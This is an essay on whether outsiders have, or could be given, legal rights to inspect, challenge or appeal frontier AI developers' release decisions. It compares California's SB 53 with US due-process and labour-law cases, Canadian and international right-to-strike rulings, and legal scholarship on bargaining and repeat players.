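# Legal rights for outsiders to audit or contest frontier AI releases, and whether such rights shift power

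## What would it mean for outsiders to have rights over a model release?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Statutes usually identify these companies by computing power and revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts heavier duties on developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The companies decide when a model is ready, who may use it and what safeguards it has. An outside party is anyone who is neither the developer nor the government, such as a user, a resident whom the model affects, a researcher, an auditor or a campaign group. Lawmakers and courts are only starting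 to work out what rights outside parties have to inspect, challenge or appeal a developer's choices.

Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so a developer that sends a model to an outside tester has not yet deployed it. Using a model only within the company does not count either, but other provisions cover internal use. A large developer must explain how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Here, "deployment decision" has the broader meaning of any choice to release, restrict, modify, withdraw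 or internally use a model.

Restricting a model can matter as much as releasing it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only limited access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly considered having the government review models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. In June, it settled for a voluntary scheme in which companies may offer the government early access. The government still had other powers that have no equivalent for outsiders. That same month, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

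Outsiders have still objected to releases. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to "halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI" until safeguards were in place, as Fortune (2023) reported. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer-advocacy group, issued an "urgent demand" that OpenAI remove its Sora 2 video tool from public release. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Anyone can write a letter, file a complaint or start a lawsuit, but outsiders have a right only when somebody else has to respond.

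### Why a company owes strangers no hearing

Public agencies are generally expected to explain their decisions. An American agency that makes a rule must usually publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and a court can examine whether it acted lawfully. The constitutional guarantee of due process adds protection when the government takes away something a person is entitled to. That guarantee does not bind private companies, and two disputes about electricity bills show how sharp this distinction is.

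In 1971 Metropolitan Edison, a private utility in Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's power, alleging unpaid bills and a tampered meter. She sued, claiming a constitutional right to adequate notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. The Supreme Court rejected her claim 6–3 in 1974 (opinions edited and reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*). Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion accepted that the state regulated the company heavily and had perhaps given it a monopoly, but held that neither fact made the company's act an act of the state. The majority required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the particular decision being challenged, and found that a regulator's approval of the company's terms did not establish that connection.

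Four years later, a couple in Memphis won on similar facts. Willie and Mary Craft had two sets of meters in their house, received two bills a month, and lost service five times while Mrs Craft tried to find out why. The main difference from Jackson's case was that the city owned their utility. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that the utility had to tell customers how to protest a threatened cut-off and let them take their complaint to staff with the authority to correct the error.

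A private body still does not become a public one just because the government licenses it, contracts with it, grants it a monopoly or regulates it extensively, according to Justia's summary of *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a case about a private operator of New York's public-access television channels. The exception is a body that performs a function traditionally and exclusively the government's. Justice Marshall, dissenting in Jackson's case, agreed that private parties often have a persuasive claim to be free of constitutional duties, because a private sector leaves room for individual choice, but he thought the claim empty for "the only electric company in town". Even on Marshall's reasoning, an outsider would struggle to have a frontier developer treated as a public body, since several developers compete and no state has given any of them a monopoly.

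Public ownership would not be enough for a campaign group either. The Crafts won partly because Tennessee law let a utility stop service only for good cause, which gave them a personal entitlement to continued service. A group that fears for the public at large has no such entitlement.

All of this is a default that legislatures can change. Metropolitan Edison's approved terms obliged it to give customers reasonable notice, whatever the Constitution required. SB 53 likewise makes private developers publish information they could otherwise keep to themselves. The practical question is which duties a legislature should impose and how strong they should be.

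### A ladder of rights

Suppose a large developer announces that it will release a new model in a week, and a campaign group believes the model would help unskilled attackers break into hospital computers. Without any rights over the release, the group can publish its fears, petition the company and call reporters.

A right to information is the weakest right the law might add. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the group might first read it on release day. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as possible. It must also give people a way to contact it, but the provision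 does not require it to answer. If the group had the report a week before release, it could look for a gap, such as the lack of any test on hospital systems, and raise it publicly.

Access for inspection lets the group, or an expert acting for it, choose what to examine by testing the model or reading the test records. A right to information doesn't give them that choice. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) illustrates the difference with automated decisions about individuals. A rejected loan applicant learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high, but she cannot check whether that is right. Among the cases the paper examined, challengers without access to evidence succeeded in 1 of 11. That is a small sample, loan refusals are very different from model releases, and the paper argues from fairness without making a causal claim about outcomes. Its proposal could still be applied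 to model releases. Affected people would be able to rerun a decision with altered inputs and see whether the result changes, without seeing the model's internals. Similarly, the group's expert could give the new model hospital-attack requests and record its responses.

With a right to a hearing, the group could present those results on Thursday to the people who will decide on Monday. Under the Memphis ruling, whoever hears the complaint must have the authority to fix the mistake. Even so, the developer could listen and still release the model on schedule.

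If the developer also owed reasons, it would have to explain in writing why it was going ahead. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends letters that tie an outcome to a published list of factors. A reasoned refusal commits the developer to a position that the group can check. If the developer writes that the model cannot help attackers in this way, the expert's results may contradict that claim. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

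Review by someone else means the developer no longer judges its own case. For private companies, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests an internal appeals unit, structurally separate from the people who made the decision, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The company could not choose which appeals the reviewers hear or withhold the record from them. The group would file its appeal on Friday, but whether that helps depends on whether the release has to wait for the answer.

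The strongest right is the right to a binding remedy. A reviewer might order the developer to delay the model, limit it to vetted users, add a safeguard or withdraw it. A court order of this kind is called an injunction, and several litigants are now seeking one. The San Francisco plaintiffs want a halt to development. Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Among other things, they want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that such models are aligned with human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes all three efforts. Two of these three requests come from governments, which have powers that a campaign group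 lacks.

In 1969, the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein used a ladder to rank forms of citizen participation by how much power they give citizens. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) observe in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that most participatory AI projects sit near the bottom, informing or consulting people. But a legislature could grant a right on a higher rung without granting those below it. For example, it could let an outside group appeal to a tribunal without giving the group access to the model. The group would then have a strong right but very little evidence to support its appeal.

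### Five questions that fix what a right is worth

Two laws that both promise "review" can differ in five important ways: who holds the right, what triggers it, who judges, what standard the judge applies, and what the judge may order.

Gaikwad and colleagues found that governments often don't specify who holds the right. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and read 49 governance documents from 19 states to study the AI systems that states run themselves. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document disclaims any enforceable right. Agency staff answer to their superiors for this duty, and the people affected cannot invoke it. Duties of this kind are also easy to withdraw. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to give people notice and an opt-out, and its replacement in April 2025 removed both while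 keeping the agencies' inventories of their AI systems. A legislature can also make the same choice about private developers, by requiring them to report to an office and giving nobody outside it an enforceable right. To sue in American courts, a person must also have standing, which usually requires a concrete injury.

SB 53 has one channel open to everyone, but its other terms make it a weak right. Any member of the public may report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The incident must already have happened, such as a loss of control that causes injury, so the campaign group could not report next Monday's release until it had caused the harm the group fears. The Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so the group could not make anyone read its report. Incident reports are also exempt from California's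 public records law.

The standard determines what the group has to prove. A reviewer might ask whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, whether the release was reasonable given the known risks, or whether the model is safe. SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework and comply with it, so each company writes much of the standard that applies to it. A group could show that the hospital risk is real and still lose if the developer never committed in its framework to test for it.

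When a court orders a remedy often matters more than how large the remedy is. In the Memphis case, the Court held that a later suit for damages or a refund could not make up for the missing procedure, partly because losing electricity for any length of time is so final. Some model releases are even harder to reverse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone can copy them, and no court order can bring the copies back. A fine a year later might deter the next release, but it would not undo this one.

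### Process, result and power

A procedural right is a right to a step in how someone makes or reviews a decision, such as notice, a hearing, reasons or an appeal. A substantive right is a right to a particular result or standard, such as not being exposed to an unsafe product. The Crafts won a procedural right, but they still owed whatever they had properly been charged, and the Court left the correct amount for others to decide. The San Francisco plaintiffs make a substantive claim that the companies' conduct is itself unlawful under California's rules on unfair business practices and public nuisance. If a judge agreed, the conduct would be unlawful however carefully the companies had listened beforehand.

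Bargaining power is different from legal rights. It is the ability to make the other side accept terms it would otherwise refuse, because refusing would leave it worse off. Labour law, by design, protects workers' right to organise and bargain but leaves the terms to the parties' relative strength. A group without legal rights can have bargaining power if large customers would leave with it, and a full set of hearings does not guarantee any. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is responding to a legal right or to bargaining power. Hindustan Times reported that, after Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but the report does not link the pause to the motion.

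In the invented case, the developer could publish its report, admit the group's expert, hear the group on Thursday, send a careful letter on Friday and release the model on Monday as planned. It would have respected every right on the ladder short of outside review. The expert's findings might have changed someone's mind, or the prospect of a damaging letter might have led to a month's delay. The week might also have made the release seem more legitimate than it was. This leaves open whether a right to a process changes who decides.

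## Why do courts protect the right to organise but not the power to win?

Workers have long faced a problem like the campaign group's. A company makes decisions that affect them, the law guarantees them no particular result, and being allowed to complain does little on its own. Labour law's main answer is freedom of association, the right to form, join and act through groups such as trade unions. Courts have had to decide whether this right obliges anyone to listen to a union or agree with it, and whether its members may strike if no one agrees. Judges disagree about the duty to listen and the right to strike, but they have almost always refused to guarantee workers the terms they ask for.

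### Nobody has to listen

In the 1970s, the Arkansas State Highway Commission would consider a worker's grievance only if he submitted it himself rather than through his union. Two lower courts held that this violated the First Amendment, which protects speech, association and petitions to the government. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Smith v. Arkansas State Highway Employees* (1979), without hearing full argument. The Commission had ignored the union, which the Court said "it is free to do," but had not stopped anyone from joining the union, recruiting for it or arguing its case. On this view, the First Amendment protects the attempt to persuade but does not guarantee that it will work.

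The ruling probably did the union little harm. It could still represent the worker at every meeting after he filed his complaint, and he could apparently take its advice on what to write. The Court also accepted that a private employer that did the same might be breaking federal labour law. This is the reverse of the two electricity cases. A private company may have to deal with a union that a state agency can ignore, because Congress imposed that duty on private employers and the Constitution does not impose it on governments. Marshall dissented, objecting that the Court was settling an important constitutional question without a proper hearing, and pointed to earlier decisions protecting a union's right to find lawyers for its members.

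Five years later, in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court stated the principle more broadly. Minnesota required its community colleges to "meet and confer" with their teachers on matters outside ordinary wage bargaining, such as the curriculum, budgets and the choice of college presidents. Where the teachers had chosen a union, only the union could speak for them at these meetings. Twenty instructors who had not joined the union wanted a say. The Court held that they had no constitutional right to make officials listen, whether as members of the public, as public employees or as academics.

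Justice O'Connor's majority opinion relied heavily on practical reasons. She argued that governments make so many decisions affecting so many people that they would grind to a halt if the Constitution fixed whose views they had to hear, and that judges would have no workable way to define or enforce a right to be heard. She drew on a 1915 case in which Denver property owners demanded a hearing before the state raised their valuations. Justice Holmes answered that people affected by a general rule are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule".

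Holmes's answer works poorly for a private developer. Voters can remove a legislature that ignores them, but they have no vote on who runs OpenAI. They can elect legislators who might regulate the company, but that gives them only very indirect power over its decisions. Marshall, who agreed with the result in *Knight* but rejected the majority's reasoning, suggested in a footnote that when this power becomes too remote, the people affected should have a right to present their views as an alternative check. He was writing about public colleges, and no other justice joined his opinion. As an argument for legislation, his footnote still fits frontier AI better than the majority's reasoning does.

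Even in dissent in *Knight*, Justice Stevens said that high officials may choose whom to hear, but he objected to Minnesota giving one speaker a near-monopoly on access to them. The majority thought the state could reasonably want a single voice that represented most of its teachers. Any law that gives selected outsiders a hearing before a model release would face the same dispute over who gets heard.

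### A duty to bargain without a duty to agree

Congress gave many private-sector workers more rights than the Constitution does. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets employees choose a union to represent them all and requires the employer to bargain with it. The National Labor Relations Board certifies the union and hears complaints. Under Section 8(d), which Congress added in 1947, bargaining means that both sides must meet at reasonable times, confer in good faith about wages, hours and other terms of employment, and put any agreement in writing if either side asks. The section explicitly does not require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession.

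An employer can exploit this by attending every meeting with no intention of agreeing to anything. The United Steelworkers became the recognised union at H. K. Porter's plant in Danville, Virginia, in 1961. Its main demand was a "checkoff", the deduction of union dues from wages by the company. The company already deducted insurance, taxes and charitable gifts, and it deducted dues at some of its other plants. It refused in Danville because it was "not going to aid and comfort the union". The Board found that the company was refusing only to prevent any agreement, and ordered it to bargain in good faith. When that produced no checkoff, the Board ordered the company in 1968 to grant one. Both sides accepted that the Board had never before ordered anyone to agree to a particular term.

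In *H. K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the order, holding that the Board could make the company negotiate but not agree. Justice Black's majority opinion relied on the Act's 1935 legislative history, including one senator's explanation that the bill would lead the workers' representatives to the employer's office door and go no further. Black also treated freedom of contract as one of the Act's fundamental policies. He described the Board as a referee, "leaving the results of the contest to the bargaining strengths of the parties". He conceded that the Board's powers might be too weak for employers like this one, but he thought only Congress could strengthen them.

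Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Stewart. He accepted that the Board should not normally write contracts, but argued that the Act also required the Board to take whatever action would carry out the Act's policies. Because the company had no business reason for refusing the clause and was not seeking a concession in return, he would have let the Board impose it. This exception was very narrow. By his own account, the Board would lose the power as soon as any business consideration or bargaining tactic explained the refusal, so a well-advised employer would make sure to have such an explanation. A frontier developer that owed outsiders a good-faith hearing could protect itself in the same way, by recording a commercial reason for each safeguard it declined to add.

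The case also shows how slowly such a right can work. By the time the Court ruled, the dispute had lasted more than eight years, longer than ChatGPT had existed by late 2026. Black blamed this chiefly on the company's skill at finding opportunities for delay. The company was under a finding of bad faith for much of that time, yet the union still had no checkoff at the end.

Black wrote that the Act let both sides fall back on their economic strength, and that strikes and lockouts would sometimes follow a deadlock. American law could leave the result of bargaining open partly because workers could strike when talks failed. The Act protects most private-sector strikes, although the Supreme Court said in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) that an employer may permanently replace workers who strike for better pay.

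### Is it neutral to leave the parties alone?

If the government is only a referee, it has to decide whether helping one side survive a dispute counts as interference. In 1981 Congress barred households with a member on strike from joining the food stamp programme or receiving more stamps because of lost wages. Households that qualified before the strike could stay in. Two unions sued, and Louis Oberdorfer, a federal judge in Washington, struck the law down. He thought it wrongly punished strikers through their families.

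The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three in *Lyng v. Automobile Workers* (1988). Justice White admitted that the law made it harder for strikers to support themselves and that it put pressure on them to abandon their union. But the law did not forbid anyone to associate or strike, and in his view freedom of association did not oblige the government to pay for its exercise. He added that Congress could reasonably want to avoid favouring one side in a private dispute.

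Whether the ban on food stamps for strikers was neutral depends on whom strikers are compared with. Food stamps seem to be a public subsidy that helps the union hold out if strikers are compared with their employer, but the ban seems to single strikers out if they are compared with other people who have lost their income. Marshall took the second view in his dissent and called the ban a penalty on strikers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Giving Food Stamps to Strikers Upheld by Court*. White accepted that the law discriminated against strikers to some extent, but he asked only whether Congress had a rational purpose, which is an easy test to pass. The exclusion was still in force when the labour law site OnLabor discussed it in *snap for strikers*.

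Outsiders face an equivalent problem in the cost of experts and lawyers. Testing whether a new model can help someone attack a hospital takes skilled people and a good deal of computing power. A legislature could give a campaign group the right to contest a release but no money to do so, and on White's reasoning that right would be intact even if the group could never afford to use it.

### How "a meaningful process" came to include strikes

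Canadian judges started near the American position. In three cases in 1987, the Supreme Court of Canada held that freedom of association under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a constitutional bill of rights, covered neither collective bargaining nor strikes. Chief Justice Dickson, dissenting, thought this freedom mattered most where a person alone faced something larger and more powerful, such as a government or an employer. Over the next three decades, the Court moved most of the way towards his view.

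The Supreme Court of Canada changed its position on collective bargaining in *Health Services* (2007). British Columbia had passed a law, with hardly any consultation, that cancelled parts of hospital workers' contracts, including protections against contracting out their jobs. The majority held that the Charter protects workers from substantial government interference with collective bargaining. It described this as a right to a process, which does not guarantee any economic outcome or particular system of labour relations. British Columbia's teachers later relied on the ruling to challenge a similar law. Since the Charter binds governments and not private companies, a private employer's duty to bargain still had to come from a statute.

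*Fraser* (2011) concerned a separate statute for Ontario farm workers, whom the province had excluded from its ordinary labour law. The statute gave them a very limited process. They could form an association and make representations to their employer, who had to listen to spoken representations, read written ones, and confirm in writing that they had been read. The text did not require the employer to answer them. The majority upheld the statute, but only by reading into it a duty to consider the representations in good faith.

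Justice Abella, dissenting, thought the majority had invented the duty. Ontario's agriculture minister had told the legislature that the statute did not extend collective bargaining to farm workers, and Abella would have struck it down for that reason. Justice Rothstein agreed with the majority that the statute should stand, but on the ground that *Health Services* was wrong. He read the Charter as protecting workers' liberty to combine without imposing duties on anyone else, so employers had no constitutional obligation to bargain. He also thought judges were badly placed to design labour policy.

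Ontario's statute is probably the labour law closest to what a developer might willingly accept from outsiders. An inbox that the company must read costs little to run and doesn't oblige it to act on what it reads. The good-faith duty that the majority added is worth more to outsiders, because a court can at least ask whether anyone at the company considered the objection before rejecting it. But *H. K. Porter* shows that even a company that failed to do so may face few consequences.

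In *Mounted Police*, decided in January 2015, the Canadian court considered who controls the process. The federal police, the Mounties, could not form a union to bargain for them. Instead, management ran a scheme in which elected staff representatives gave their views on pay and conditions, and management had the final word. The majority held that this was not enough. Employees needed a real choice over who represented them and enough independence from management to set their own aims. The judges no longer treated consultation as equivalent to bargaining, because they did not consider a process meaningful if it denied workers any power to pursue their goals.

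Two weeks later, in *Saskatchewan Federation of Labour*, the Court extended this reasoning to strikes. Saskatchewan had passed a law that let public employers decide which of their workers were essential, and therefore could not strike, if they and the union failed to agree. Those workers had to perform all their usual duties during a strike, including the inessential ones, and the law gave them no adequate alternative for settling the dispute. Justice Abella, now writing for the majority, held that the law violated the Charter and called the right to strike an "indispensable component" of collective bargaining.

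Abella argued that if workers cannot stop work, the employer can wait for talks to deadlock and then impose the terms it wanted all along. It has little reason to concede anything earlier. A strike lets workers refuse those terms together, so the deadlock hurts the employer too. Abella claimed that this lets workers negotiate on a more equal footing, not that it produces a fair settlement, or any settlement. The Court could therefore keep saying that the Charter protects a process and not an outcome, while including in that process a means of putting pressure on the employer.

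Justices Rothstein and Wagner dissented on this point. They thought elected legislatures were better able to balance the interests of workers, employers and the public, and that a constitutional right to strike would favour one side and make the imbalance hard to correct. The objection has some force in a hospital, where a strike also hurts patients who have no part in the negotiation. The majority let governments restrict strikes in essential services as long as they offer a fair substitute. Workers who lose the right to strike usually get arbitration instead, in which an independent person, whom the employer does not control, hears both sides and sets the terms.

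### What the World Court held in 2026

In 2023, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all have votes, referred the same argument to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. The ILO's Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, protects freedom of association but doesn't mention strikes. ILO committees had come to treat the right to strike as part of that freedom. Employers' representatives had contested this since 1989, and in 2012 the dispute stopped the committee that examines countries' breaches from discussing any cases.

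On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that ILO Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) starts with the treaty's text, which says that workers' organisations may organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes". The treaty defines these organisations as bodies that further and defend their members' interests. Unions strike for that purpose, so the majority read "activities" as wide enough to include strikes. The majority then considered the treaty's purpose. Its preamble presents freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions, and the judges described strikes as one of the main tools that make that freedom effective.

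Other evidence supported the same conclusion to varying degrees. A 1966 UN human rights treaty expressly protects the right to strike, and most parties to Convention No. 87 had accepted the ILO committees' reading of it. But several governments had objected, so the Court declined to conclude that the parties' practice showed agreement on the point. It also found the Convention's drafting records inconclusive.

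Judge Tomka, one of the four dissenters, thought that the Convention protected the formation and internal running of unions but no particular form of economic pressure. Judge Xue called the ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", as quoted in the Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*. Commentators have been more favourable to the result. Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’*, were surprised only that the vote was not unanimous, while Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, accepted the outcome but questioned the Court's reasoning. The words alone allow Tomka's reading, since "activities" could mean meetings and newsletters, but it leaves unions hardly any way to do their job of defending members. That is a reason why the treaty ought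 to cover strikes, but it is weaker evidence that the governments who signed it thought it did.

The Court said its ruling did not decide the content or limits of the right to strike, or the conditions for using it. An early draft of the ILO's request also included the question of whether the organisation's expert committee could set those limits, but the Governing Body dropped that question before voting and the judges declined to restore it. Employers and unions mostly fight over the limits. At the hearings, a representative of the International Organisation of Employers argued that countries treat matters such as strikes in emergency services so differently that an abstract right would settle nothing, according to The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike*.

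The opinion is also advisory, so it binds nobody directly. The Los Angeles Times' *United Nations’ top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) reported that 158 countries have ratified the Convention and that the United States has not. The opinion will mainly help unions in countries that have ratified it, where lawyers can now cite the opinion when a government or an employer challenges a strike.

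### Who is close enough to have a right to bargain?

All of these rights depend on a relationship between workers and an employer, and courts have been strict about who has one. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that collective bargaining had become an essential element of freedom of association under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Earlier judgments had given unions a right to try to get employers to listen, and left states free to decide whether to protect bargaining. A union of municipal employees in Gaziantep had reached an agreement with the municipality, but Turkish courts refused to recognise the agreement. Since the municipality had bargained willingly, the judges did not have to decide whether a private company must bargain against its will.

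The UK Supreme Court faced that question in the Deliveroo case in 2023. A small union wanted the food delivery company to recognise it as representing riders in part of north London. The riders could turn down jobs, work for competitors and send substitutes, with almost no restrictions. The judges held unanimously that the riders were not in an employment relationship, so the trade union rights in Article 11 did not apply to them. They added that even if those rights had applied, Article 11 would not have required the UK to make a company bargain. The riders could still join the union, and Deliveroo could still choose to talk to it.

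The Canadian court took a softer position in *Société des casinos* (2024). Quebec's Labour Code excludes managers, and supervisors at the province's state-owned casinos argued that this violated their freedom of association. The majority agreed that the Charter protects managers too, but upheld the exclusion. The employer already recognised the supervisors' association and had a written agreement with it on how the two would deal with each other, so the exclusion did not substantially interfere with the supervisors' ability to bargain. The Charter did not entitle them to the particular system other workers had.

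An outside party has a weaker connection to a frontier developer than a rider has to Deliveroo. The riders did the company's work and were paid for it, while a resident who fears that a model will help someone attack the local hospital may have had no dealings with the developer. Courts are therefore very unlikely to hold that freedom of association includes a right to bargain over model releases, and a legislature that wanted such a right would have to create it.

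### Objectors with nothing to withhold

Legislatures have created such duties before. When Congress passed the 1935 Act, opponents argued that it had no constitutional power to make a private company recognise a union. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1937 by five votes to four.

The tests in the Canadian rulings also apply beyond employment. Someone judging a developer's advisory panel could ask, as the judges did in *Mounted Police*, whether the people affected chose its members and whether the company can dismiss them or set their agenda. *Fraser* suggests asking whether the company has to consider what it hears or merely acknowledge it. A panel that fails these tests may still give the company useful advice, but it does not give outsiders a way to pursue aims the company does not share.

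Union representation is harder to transfer to AI. A union speaks for a defined group of workers, who can vote it in or out. A frontier model has no comparable electorate, because it may affect people in every country, some of whom want it released sooner. Nobody elected the nonprofits now suing in San Francisco to represent the public. If a law gave one of them the sole right to negotiate with the developer, it would have a monopoly like the one that troubled Stevens in *Knight*, but without the majority vote that justified it for his colleagues. If the law gave every group that right, the developer could reasonably complain that no agreement would be final.

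The largest difference is that workers can strike, which stops the employer's business because it needs their labour. Most outsiders have nothing that a developer needs. A few do, such as a large customer that could cancel its contract or a well-known testing organisation that could refuse to endorse a release. A developer's own engineers could stop work, but they are insiders whose interests may be quite different from the public's. The campaign group in the earlier example can neither cancel a contract nor strike. By the reasoning of the *Saskatchewan* majority, a developer that heard the group's objections would have little reason to give way, because it could release the model anyway and lose nothing.

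A legislature could give outsiders a substitute, for example by requiring a release to wait while somebody considers their objection. But this would differ from a strike in a way that supports the developers' case against it. Strikers lose their wages for as long as they stay out, which gives them a reason to drop weak demands and settle. A group that could delay a model by filing a form would lose almost nothing from the delay, while the developer and its customers would lose a great deal. The group might object to everything, or a competitor might pay it to object.

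In arbitration, the usual Canadian substitute for a strike in essential services, the outcome doesn't depend on either side's ability to inflict losses. If model releases were subject to arbitration, an outside reviewer could quickly reject a weak objection and hold the model back for a strong one. This would also give someone other than the developer power over the terms of the release, the kind of power the US Supreme Court refused to let the National Labor Relations Board exercise in *H. K. Porter*.

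## When could a right to be heard change a decision?

An outsider who cannot strike or cancel a contract may still be able to sue. A developer that expects a lawsuit to be expensive may change a release before anyone files one, so the number of cases outsiders win is a poor measure of how much their rights affect releases. Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about when the threat of a lawsuit changes what people do. They mostly studied divorces, tenancies, workplaces and government agencies, but their arguments also help predict how a developer would respond.

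### What happens if talks fail

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) estimated that fewer than one in ten divorcing American couples took a contested issue to court. The rest settled questions about money and children between themselves, then asked a judge to approve the agreement. In Connecticut, the approval hearings lasted four minutes on average.

The law still affected these private agreements, because each spouse had some idea of what a judge would order if they failed to agree. Mnookin and Kornhauser called these expected orders "bargaining chips". If judges normally give custody to mothers, a father who wants more time with his children has to offer something in return. His position improves if judges stop favouring mothers, even if he never goes to court. Some fathers would use this advantage to pay less alimony rather than to get more time with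 their children.

They illustrated the logic with a couple dividing shares worth $10,000, where a trial would cost each spouse $1,000. If a judge is certain to split the shares equally, each spouse would end up with $4,000 after a trial. Suppose the husband threatens to sue unless his wife accepts $4,500. She should refuse, because he would get more by settling for $5,000 each than by suing. She might give in if she thought he was spiteful enough to sue anyway. Suppose instead that the judge is equally likely to give all the shares to either spouse. The average result is the same, but a spouse who cannot risk getting nothing may settle for much less than $5,000. In general, whoever can better bear the expense and strain of a dispute has the advantage.

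The campaign group that fears a new model will help people attack hospitals therefore needs to know what a court would order if the developer rejected its objection. If the law requires only a hearing and written reasons, the group's only leverage is the trouble of holding the hearing, which leaves it in much the same position as the union in *H. K. Porter*. A stronger right could produce a deal that doesn't help the public. The group might drop its objection in return for a donation or a seat on an advisory panel, just as a father might trade his claim to custody for lower payments.

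Mnookin and Kornhauser admitted that no theory of bargaining allowed confident predictions about how a change in the law would alter the deals people make. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* developed this doubt through interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women. It suggested that the law's effect depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers, and whether they know others who can inform them. Likewise, a right to contest a model release would do little for a hospital that had never thought of contesting one as possible.

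### The advantage of having done it before

A campaign group and a frontier developer differ in how much experience they have with the courts, whereas divorcing spouses are usually about equally new to them. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", such as someone injured in a car accident, from "repeat players", such as the insurance company that person sues. He called the essay speculative. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer later reassessed it in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* and described it as perhaps the most influential article in its field.

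Some of a repeat player's advantages are obvious. An insurance company writes the contract and keeps the records long before a dispute begins. Its staff specialists get to know the court officials. The company can also risk losing a case, because each one is small compared with its whole business. An injured person claiming against it may have everything at stake and will often accept a low offer to avoid the risk.

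Repeat players can also influence what the law becomes. An injured person who gets a good offer takes the money, but the company also cares about future cases. It can settle those it expects to lose and fight those likely to produce a helpful ruling, so the precedents tend to come from cases that suit it. Galanter gave the example of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a law requiring good faith. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer.

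A favourable law may do little for people who don't know how to use it. After tenants in Detroit gained new defences against eviction, they raised them in only 3% of cases, and landlords got everything they asked for in 97%.

If a law let outsiders contest releases, a frontier developer would be a repeat player, facing many challenges over time. It could quietly agree to the extra testing that a well-prepared group wanted, then go to court against a badly prepared one. The first rulings on what counts as an adequate safety test might then come from weak challenges. Campaign groups that watched every release could also become repeat players, unlike a hospital that objected to one model.

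Galanter's typical repeat player, such as an insurance company, has little at stake in any single case, but a three-month delay to a flagship model could cost a developer a great deal. He described a similar effect in class actions, which combine many people's claims into one lawsuit. A company worth a billion dollars that faces a possible $2 billion judgment cannot treat the case as one gamble among many. One-shotters can also fight without worrying about their future relationship with the other side. A group that wants nothing from the developer is therefore harder to buy off than a testing organisation that hopes for access to the next model.

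*A Classic at 25* argues that success in court explains relatively little of why powerful people and organisations do so well in social life. A developer that lost every lawsuit over its releases would still employ the engineers, own the computers and choose what to build next. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a right to sue, although it does not rule out a well-timed lawsuit changing a release.

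Galanter expected new legal rules to do little on their own unless they changed the parties' strategic position. He thought the most powerful rules were those that allow class actions, cover the lawyers' fees of people who sue, or provide temporary remedies while a case continues. Money for an expert and an order holding back the model would probably help the campaign group more than a better definition of "unsafe".

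### Compliance on paper

A developer can also comply with a new law without changing its decisions. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against workplace discrimination. These laws left much unclear, so employers wrote equal-opportunity policies, appointed officers and created internal complaint procedures to show compliance. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked, and that employers therefore helped define what the law required of them.

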